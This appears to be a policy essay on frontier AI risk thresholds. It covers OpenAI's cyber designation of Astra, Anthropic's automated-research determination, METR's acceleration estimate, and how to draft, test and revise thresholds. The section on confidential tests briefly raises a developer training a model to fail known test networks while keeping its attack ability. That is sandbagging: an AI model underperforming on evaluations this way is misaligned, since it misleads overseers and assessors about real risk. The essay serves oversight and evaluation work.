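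The reply is weaker if "many" means many kinds of system. Equipment that controls a factory or a power station may run unusual software that an attacker can't easily obtain and study. An attacker can test a browser attack thousands of times on a private copy of the browser without setting off an alarm, but may get only one try at a power station. And turning an ordinary user's access into full control is useful only to an attacker who already has that access.

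It is also unclear how well the expert-led assessments support the words "without human intervention", because OpenAI's summary does not specify how much the experts contributed by choosing targets or directing Astra's attention. Results from later tests were mixed. Astra solved none of Irregular's elite challenges, but it completed AISI's Zero Energy range in every finished run.

The evidence therefore shows that Astra could break a few well-defended products, and probably many others. That was enough to justify the designation, because OpenAI had already decided that failing to rule out the capability was a reason to act. The same range of tests would be much too narrow to show that a model lacks the capability. If Astra had failed on all 20 flaws in V8, OpenAI would have learned very little about its ability to attack other software.

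### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

OpenAI took less than a month to go from "cannot rule out" to a designation. Anthropic took nine months to reach a determination about automated AI research, and changed the threshold during that time.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force for fully automating entry-level research work. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, and had already promised to do the same for every later model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This was sensible, because the precaution no longer depended on settling whether the model had crossed the threshold.

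Two weeks later, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy replaced that threshold with the one about replacing all its researchers or doubling the pace of progress. A developer can change whether a threshold counts as crossed by rewording it, as Anthropic's revised threshold for novel weapons shows. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the old wording covered AI that could "significantly help" the relevant actors. Anthropic says its models may now do that but don't meet the new wording, which requires them to substitute for scarce experts. The new wording may describe the danger better, as Anthropic argues, but outsiders can't treat "not crossed" as the same finding before and after the change.

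In its August risk report, Anthropic concluded that its models did not meet the research threshold. AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Webull, a brokerage, reported that Anthropic had lowered its confidence in this judgement because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", although the company thought its central estimate, just below 2, was more likely too high than too low. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that one of its indicators implied a factor of 1.97. No available method could distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the result depended on the burden of proof. If Anthropic had been required to rule out a crossing, the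 same evidence would have counted as a crossing, or at least as a reason to act.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. These positions are compatible because METR treats the threshold as an early warning, meant to come well before disaster. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards "not crossed" for July, so METR was not accusing Anthropic of missing an obvious crossing.

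### METR's estimate of the pace

METR also investigated the pace of Anthropic's progress. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings, which METR published on 5 November. The main estimates compare Anthropic's recent progress with its progress between March 2024 and October 2025:

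| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Scores on Anthropic's capability index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index scores under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index scores with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

A doubling is well within this uncertainty, so the index scores neither establish one nor rule it out. The figure of 1.4 is harder to interpret. It may be lower because the earlier scores of Anthropic's models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

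Anthropic's threshold also requires automation to be a plausible cause of much of the doubling. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. That would satisfy the causal condition, because the threshold doesn't require AI to produce the whole doubling.

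The choice of earlier period matters too. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that scores for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast as those for other models. An evaluator who uses the years before reasoning models as the comparison period could therefore mistake the effect of a new training method for the effect of automated research. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, shortly before the faster trend. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because another new method could have arrived since.

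Anthropic's unreleased models also affected the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a one-off jump followed by progress at the usual rate, but that this pattern no longer fits once the internal models are included. He also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read her colleagues' assessment and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

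METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and Lorica (2026) cautions in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that progress on messier work may differ. A company could double its progress on programming tests without doubling its progress on research that has no clear answer.

Outsiders can't check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and took no payment. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. These steps make the assessment more credible, but readers still have to trust METR's interpretation of the redacted evidence.

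### A threshold met on expected progress

Anthropic announced its determination in a prospectus, a document that a company files before selling shares to the public. Zinner traces how the wording changed:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
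- On 10 November, it wrote that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, and not on what it had observed from current models.

On 9 November, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests. In it, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

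Both statements can be true because the system card is about one model, while the filing is about the pace of the whole company. Anthropic had already tested the model in the card, and it did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers. But staff could use Mythos 5.2 to write code, another model to check it and an unreleased one to design experiments. Together these models might double the company's pace, even if none of them could replace its staff. The filing also includes models that Anthropic had not yet built.

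The two documents are still hard to reconcile. The pace of progress is not a property of a single model, so it is unclear what it would mean for Mythos 5.2 alone to meet that part of the threshold. A day before Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, someone who had read only the system card could reasonably have concluded that the threshold was still some way off.

A prospectus is also an unusual place to announce a safety determination. Companies have a legal reason to disclose risks there, which may encourage them to report a crossing early. They also want to attract investors, who may see faster research as good news. Neither incentive shows that the determination was wrong, but the filing did not specify which future models Anthropic meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

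The determination brings several of Anthropic's plans into effect, including comprehensive records of its AI development and external review of its risk reports. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic's policy allows it to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, so the timing alone doesn't show that the determination caused this one.

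### Tests, judgement and observed effects

Astra's case moved faster mainly because OpenAI was asking whether a model could do something, and a few successful attacks on hardened software provided much of the answer. Anthropic was asking how fast a company was progressing and why. No single test result could have settled that, because the answer requires a series of models and an estimate of what would have happened without AI.

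Tests gave OpenAI a warning within days, but both OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests soon stopped measuring further gains. ExploitBench could not measure any improvement after Astra scored 100%, and Anthropic's tests of research tasks stopped registering gains just as it began to matter whether the threshold had been crossed. OpenAI could build a replacement because people keep finding new software flaws. A replacement is harder to build for research that takes a team several months, because each trial would also take months.

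Experts can judge evidence that no test covers, such as an attack on a real browser or researchers' accounts of how they work. Their judgement is more useful to outsiders when it gives them something they can check. Astra found two previously unknown flaws in V8, which OpenAI was disclosing to the software's maintainers, who could confirm that the flaws were real. Nobody can confirm Anthropic's forecasts about future models until those models exist, and by then the forecasts will no longer be needed as a warning.

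Observed effects are closest to what a threshold is meant to guard against, but they arrive late. Suppose a company produces a model every three months and needs four models to distinguish a doubled pace from chance. It would discover the doubling after a year, having already made two years' worth of progress at the old pace. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned that extreme acceleration might be hard to detect or to rule out in advance, and recommended better access to companies' internal indicators.

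Anthropic's wording, "observe or expect", deals with the delay by letting a forecast count. This is better for an early warning than waiting for proof, but it makes the decision depend on evidence that the company controls. METR's access reduced that problem for the acceleration that had already happened, but did much less for the forecasts behind the November determination, because METR could not publish what it had seen of them.

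## How to write a threshold that names its environments

OpenAI's Critical threshold left room for argument about Astra because nobody had fixed the meaning of "many" or "hardened" before the tests began. Clearer wording would not have produced better evidence, but it would have settled in advance what evidence to look for. A complete threshold has ten parts:

- Actor and resources: who attempts the harm, with what training, money and help.
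- Harmful outcome: what the actor is trying to bring about.
- Class of environments: the kinds of target and their defences.
- Tools and budget: the scaffold, computing power and time for each attempt.
- Baseline date: the date that fixes which tools the comparison group can use.
- Success criterion: how to combine results from different environments, and the cut-off.
- Required evidence: which tests, how many and who judges them.
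- Margin: how far below the dangerous level the developer acts.
- Resulting action: what the developer must then do, and by when.
- Retesting conditions: which changes reopen the assessment.

Most company thresholds contain only a few of these. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the cyber thresholds and criticised vague words such as "meaningful", missing baselines, and wording that could apply to either a novice or an expert. It also found some useful exceptions. A model meets one of the AI company Magic's conditions if a malicious actor using it would have a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure, given the skills of a talented computer science student, three months and $1 million of computing. This condition specifies the actor, the time and the budget, but not the defences or what counts as a substantial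 chance.

### Rewriting a vague threshold

Suppose a fictional company's policy applies to any model that "significantly helps malicious actors carry out serious cyberattacks". The numbers in the rewrite below are illustrative, and another drafter could reasonably choose different ones.

The drafter begins with the actor and the harm. "Malicious actors" could mean a bored student or an intelligence service, and an estimate of expected harm can help decide which of them to guard against. This drafter chooses a less skilled attacker:

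> The model significantly helps one person with ordinary IT training to stop a hospital's emergency care for at least three days.

Hospitals differ greatly in their defences, so the drafter describes three classes of network. Poorly defended networks run old software, and nobody watches the alarms. Ordinary networks run recent software, and staff respond to alarms within a working day. Well-defended networks also have a security team on duty day and night. In all three, the attacker starts outside the network without a stolen password. The attacker has one week, $10,000 for computing, and any publicly available scaffold or tool.

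Publishing these descriptions helps attackers very little, since they already know that hospitals have alarms and staff. A list of weaknesses in the test networks, or the scaffold that worked best against them, would help attackers much more, so the company keeps those confidential.

For the baseline, the drafter chooses a similar person using the public tools of December 2023. That comparison will become harder to arrange each year, so the company runs the baseline trials as soon as it adopts the threshold and saves the tools in case it needs to repeat the trials.

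The success criterion could be the average over all three classes, the result in the worst class (where the model adds most to the danger), or any success that evaluators can reliably repeat. The next table shows invented results for one model.

| Class of network | Weight | Success with 2023 tools | Success with the model | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly defended | 0.2 | 35% | 40% | 5 |
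| Ordinary | 0.6 | 1% | 15% | 14 |
| Well defended | 0.2 | 0% | 2% | 2 |
| Weighted average | | 7.6% | 17.4% | 9.8 |

If the cut-off is a rise of 10 points, the model stays just below it on average but crosses it in the ordinary class. An average makes sense if attackers pick hospitals at random. Attackers who can choose their targets will go where the model helps them most, so the drafter uses the class with the largest rise. A threshold that counts any repeatable success would also flag the two-point rise in well-defended networks. That rule would suit a harm so severe that a single success would be a catastrophe.

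The company also needs a safety margin for weak elicitation and for progress between tests, so it decides to act unless it can rule out a rise of five percentage points. Where the baseline is close to zero, it would be enough for the model to fail on all of 59 different simulated networks, because that rules out a success rate above about 5%. But on poorly defended networks, where people often succeed without AI, the company would need about 490 attempts with the model and 490 without it, even if both groups did equally well.

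That is too expensive, so the drafter leaves poorly defended networks to a separate threshold based on cost. Magic has such a condition, which applies if a model makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find new software flaws or break critical infrastructure.

The finished version reads:

> The company must restrict the model unless tests show, with 95% confidence, that it raises an attacker's chance of stopping a hospital's emergency care for three days by less than five percentage points. The attacker is one person with ordinary IT training, one week, $10,000 for computing and any publicly available tool, who starts outside the network without a password. The increase is measured against a similar person using the public tools of December 2023. The company tests at least 59 ordinary simulated networks and at least 59 well-defended ones, and must meet the standard for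 each group. If it cannot, it limits the model to vetted users within two days and keeps the weights private until an independent assessor accepts its safeguards. It repeats the assessment whenever one of the listed retesting conditions is met.

People could still disagree about whether a simulated network resembles a real hospital's, or whether a particular volunteer has "ordinary IT training". But these disagreements are much narrower than a dispute about what "significantly helps" means, and evidence can help resolve them.

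### Three published proposals

Other researchers have worked on parts of this drafting problem. In 2024, Karnofsky proposed criteria for choosing tripwires. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules for deciding whether a model gives non-experts dangerous help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Jackson and colleagues propose calculating the probability that a model's cyber risk has become intolerable.

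| Proposal | What goes in | What comes out | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Threat models, rough damage estimates and expert opinion | A described capability and a very hard test for it | None; the proposal is a sketch |
| Gupta and colleagues | A type of actor, attack scenarios, a baseline and a decision rule | A verdict for each type of weapon | A study with 527 participants, then a retest |
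| Jackson and colleagues | Test results, incident data and expert estimates | The probability of each level of risk | An illustrative case about phishing |

Karnofsky's criteria are most useful for deciding whether a threshold is worth having. Besides resting on a plausible threat model, a tripwire should concern a capability that might arrive fairly soon and a risk that could be hard to reduce, because if a cheap safeguard would solve the problem, the developer can adopt it now. The potential damage should also be very high, with a real chance of more than $100 billion in losses or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. The damage estimate has to account for how people would respond. For example, banks hit by a wave of AI fraud would improve their defences before losses grew that large.

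Although the hospital threshold is precisely worded, it would probably fail the damage test, because closing one emergency department for three days is terrible but doesn't cost $10 billion. A drafter who accepts Karnofsky's criteria would have to choose a larger harm, such as shutting down hundreds of hospitals at once, which is much harder to simulate.

Karnofsky's last criterion is that the description should help evaluators design a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within about a year. One of the two cyber tripwires applies if AI could raise a moderately resourced state programme to the level of the best intelligence services. In its limit eval, people with the skills of that programme's staff would use the model to attack organisations that had agreed to take part. The other tripwire is a dramatic increase in how fast people discover valuable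 new software flaws, and its limit eval would measure whether professional researchers find them faster with the model.

Evaluators can then design tests that are easier to run, covering skills a model would need to pass the limit eval. If a model passes the limit eval itself, no remaining practical test could provide reassurance, so Karnofsky would have the developer assume that the capability may well be present.

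### A decision rule tried on 527 people

Gupta and colleagues, who include researchers at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, have gone furthest in testing a complete rule. Participants with limited training in the relevant field wrote plans for fictional attacks. Most scenarios involved a lone attacker with $7,500 who aimed to cause at least 100 casualties. One group could use only ordinary internet search, and another had an unreleased AI model from the start. A third group wrote plans without the model on the first day and revised them with it on the second. This design allows the model's help with creating a plan to be measured separately from its help with improving one.

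Experts who didn't know which participants had used the model then rated the plans. The model counted as giving "material uplift" only if at least one measure of quality improved by a tenth of its scale or more and the improvement was statistically significant. Both conditions had to hold for new and revised plans alike.

Only the radiological plans met this standard. But the experts rated the model's instructions equal to an expert's in at least 19% of cases for every type of weapon, and in 69% of cases for chemical weapons. A threshold worded as "gives expert-level instruction" would therefore have covered all four types of weapon, while "materially improves plans" covered only radiological weapons.

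The rule avoids false alarms better than it catches real dangers. If the model helps with both tasks, and the study has an independent 80% chance of detecting each effect, the study will detect both only 64% of the time. An attacker might also need only one kind of help. The chemical plans improved somewhat in operational planning when participants revised them, but the rule did not count this as material uplift.

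The minimum improvement can also exclude large relative increases. A rise in estimated success from 2% to 11% would not count, although it makes success more than five times as likely. A developer that has to show its model is safe would need a stricter rule.

Nobody carried out the plans, so the ratings depend on experts' judgement of what would work. After the study, the developer added safety training and improved its filters, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in repeat tests. Those results are good evidence about the version with safeguards, but not about a stolen copy without them.

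### Thresholds as probabilities

Jackson and colleagues object to treating thresholds as yes-or-no lines and suggest using a Bayesian network. The network is a diagram of linked variables, with probabilities that describe how each variable affects the next. When new evidence arrives, a program updates every probability that depends on it.

A small invented network shows the method. Suppose experts think there is a 20% chance that a model can get past hospital alarms. A model with this ability passes a certain test 90% of the time, and one without it passes 30% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it has the ability becomes

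0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.43

Suppose the yearly chance of a major attack is 10% if the model has the ability and 1% if it doesn't. The overall chance was 2.8% before the test and is 4.9% after it. If hospitals then improved their defences enough to cut the 10% to 4%, the overall chance would fall to 2.3%.

A real network would have many more variables. For phishing, Jackson and colleagues suggest including how convincing the messages are, how well attackers target them, and how much of the work attackers can automate. They cite an experiment in which 54% of recipients clicked on links in automated, personalised messages, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. This result could inform one variable, but a click may not lead to a serious breach, so the network would need other variables for what happens after it.

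Such a network can also show which uncertain number affects the result most, and therefore which test to run next. Engineers and safety researchers already use Bayesian networks for rare accidents, such as ship collisions and chain reactions in chemical plants. For AI, however, Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that data are scarce, experts disagree, and nobody has an objective set of past cases for checking predictions about intolerable risk.

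The method is more useful for setting and revising thresholds than for replacing them, because someone still has to decide what probability is too high.

### When an unchanged model needs a new assessment

In the small network, the risk fell when hospitals improved their defences, although the model stayed the same. If defences weaken, an unchanged model can cross a threshold.

| Event | How the risk can rise | What to reassess |
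|---|---|---|
| New tools or a better scaffold | The model gets past a step that used to stop it | Tasks the model previously failed |
| Longer runs or cheaper computing | The attacker gets more attempts | Success at the new limit |
| Wider access | More people can misuse the model, or it can reach more systems | Safeguards and the threat model |
| Release of the weights | Anyone can remove safeguards and keep improving the model | Everything, before the release |
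| Weaker defences | Real targets become easier than the test networks | The class of environments |
| A serious incident or near miss | An assumption in the assessment proves wrong | That assumption and anything based on it |

Cheaper computing can raise an attacker's chance of success, an effect that is easy to overlook. Suppose each attempt on a well-defended hospital costs $2,000 and has an independent 0.8% chance of success. With $10,000, an attacker can make five attempts and has a 3.9% chance of succeeding at least once. If cheaper computing halves the cost of each attempt, $10,000 buys ten attempts and the chance rises to 7.7%, which is above the five-point line.

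Wider access may not require another capability test. Opening a model to the public doesn't make it more skilled, but safeguards that were adequate for a few vetted customers may no longer be enough. Releasing the weights is different because the developer can't take them back, so the assessment must happen before release and must allow for improvements others will make later.

The most detailed retesting rules come from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to comply with parts of the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, based for example on time, training compute, user access or the computing power a model uses when it runs. These tests can lead to a full assessment. Signatories must also do a full assessment before putting a model on the market,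 and again when something materially undermines their reasons for considering its risks acceptable. Examples include new tools, more computing power, a change in how people use the model, a serious incident, and evidence that earlier tests were a poor guide to the real world.

If the company plans such a change itself, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed model. It must also state in advance which foreseeable conditions would invalidate its case for safety, a requirement close to the drafting method's list of retesting conditions.

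A signatory must send the EU's AI Office an updated report for its most capable models at least every six months. One exception is for a model whose capabilities, tendencies and access to resources have not changed since the last report. Under this exception, a signatory could skip the update even though weaker defences have made the model more dangerous. The general duty to respond to new evidence would still apply, but only if the signatory notices the problem. A better rule would also require the signatory to confirm every six months that its description of the outside world is still accurate.

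### Confidential tests

A company that wants to stay below a precise threshold could train its model to fail on known test networks while leaving it able to attack others. Vague wording would make this harder, but would also make it harder for anyone else to tell whether the model had crossed the threshold.

One remedy is to publish the standard and keep the test items confidential. In the hospital example, the attacker's resources and the classes of network would be public, but an outside body would build the test networks and replace them regularly. If a model failed on every published example but succeeded on 20% of the confidential ones, the assessor would know something was wrong with either the model's training or the published examples.

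*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar division to compare dangerous capabilities. It measures how much a model knows, how well the service resists misuse, and how dangerous its answers are when it complies. Among 12 commercial models, those with similar knowledge often differed greatly in their resistance to misuse. Jin, Zhang and colleagues share the framework and detailed scores but restrict access to hazardous prompts and answers.

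Jin and colleagues' results also illustrate a weakness of tests that outsiders can't inspect. An AI judge ranked the harmfulness of answers in roughly the same order as human experts, but its scores averaged 18.4 points higher on a 100-point scale. An answer that the experts scored at 45 would typically get about 63 from the judge, which would cross a cut-off of 60. Jin and colleagues found this by comparing the judge with experts, so they use the judge only to rank models. Anyone who runs a confidential test for a threshold should publish a similar check.

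Confidentiality also has to protect both the evaluators' tests and the company's secrets. If evaluators run secret tests on a company's own computers, the company may be able to see them. The European Commission's Code forbids signatories from training on outside evaluators' tests without permission, and limits how they can store or analyse those tests. Companies must give the AI Office almost completely unredacted reports, but they only have to publish summaries, from which they can remove security details and trade secrets. Those summaries should at least include the wording of the threshold, the number of trials and how far the result was from the cut-off, since none of these would help an attacker much.

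### Independent assessors

Flexible wording can cover unexpected cases, but it lets a developer judge itself. An independent assessor reduces this problem, but if the assessor has to interpret a phrase like "significantly helps", their discretion simply replaces the company's. Independent assessment works best when the wording is already fairly precise.

Under the Code, signatories must normally use outside evaluators who don't depend on them financially. A company can go ahead without them if it searches early, finds no one qualified, and allows for the extra uncertainty. That exception is understandable while qualified evaluators are scarce, but it leaves the company judging itself. The European Commission has held a workshop on the problem, which it describes in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

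Assessors also need enough time. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. That might be enough for the hospital trials if many people worked in parallel, but METR spent 11 weeks investigating the pace of research at Anthropic.

Companies can also separate duties internally. The Code suggests an arrangement in which the executive who monitors risk can't also run research or product development. This separation makes it harder for the person launching a model to approve its safety case, but everyone involved still works for a company that benefits from the launch. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a detailed checklist for dividing these responsibilities.

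A regulator can also put pressure on companies. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff in late July (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100 for the AI Office's safety unit. With so few people, the Commission will probably have to rely on companies and outside evaluators for most testing.

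### Scheduled revision

Fixed wording quickly becomes outdated. In two years, "recent software" and "any publicly available tool" will mean something different, and attackers may have found ways around today's alarms. The drafting chairs recommended reviewing the Code on a regular schedule, such as every two years, with emergency changes only in rare cases. Signatories must also review their own frameworks at least once a year.

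Different parts of a threshold need different review schedules. The harmful outcome and the type of attacker may stay the same for several years, so reviewing them every two years is reasonable. The description of defences probably needs checking every six months, and evaluators may need new test networks for every major model. Separate schedules let evaluators improve the tests without giving the company a chance to change how much harm it will accept.

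Revising a threshold is most open to abuse when a model is close to it. Suppose tests can't rule out a six-point rise in the attacker's success rate, and the company then raises the cut-off from five points to eight. The new cut-off might be better, but it also benefits the company. A simple safeguard is to publish the result under both cut-offs and apply the new one only to models whose training begins after the change. The current model would still have crossed the five-point cut-off, so the company would still have to restrict it.
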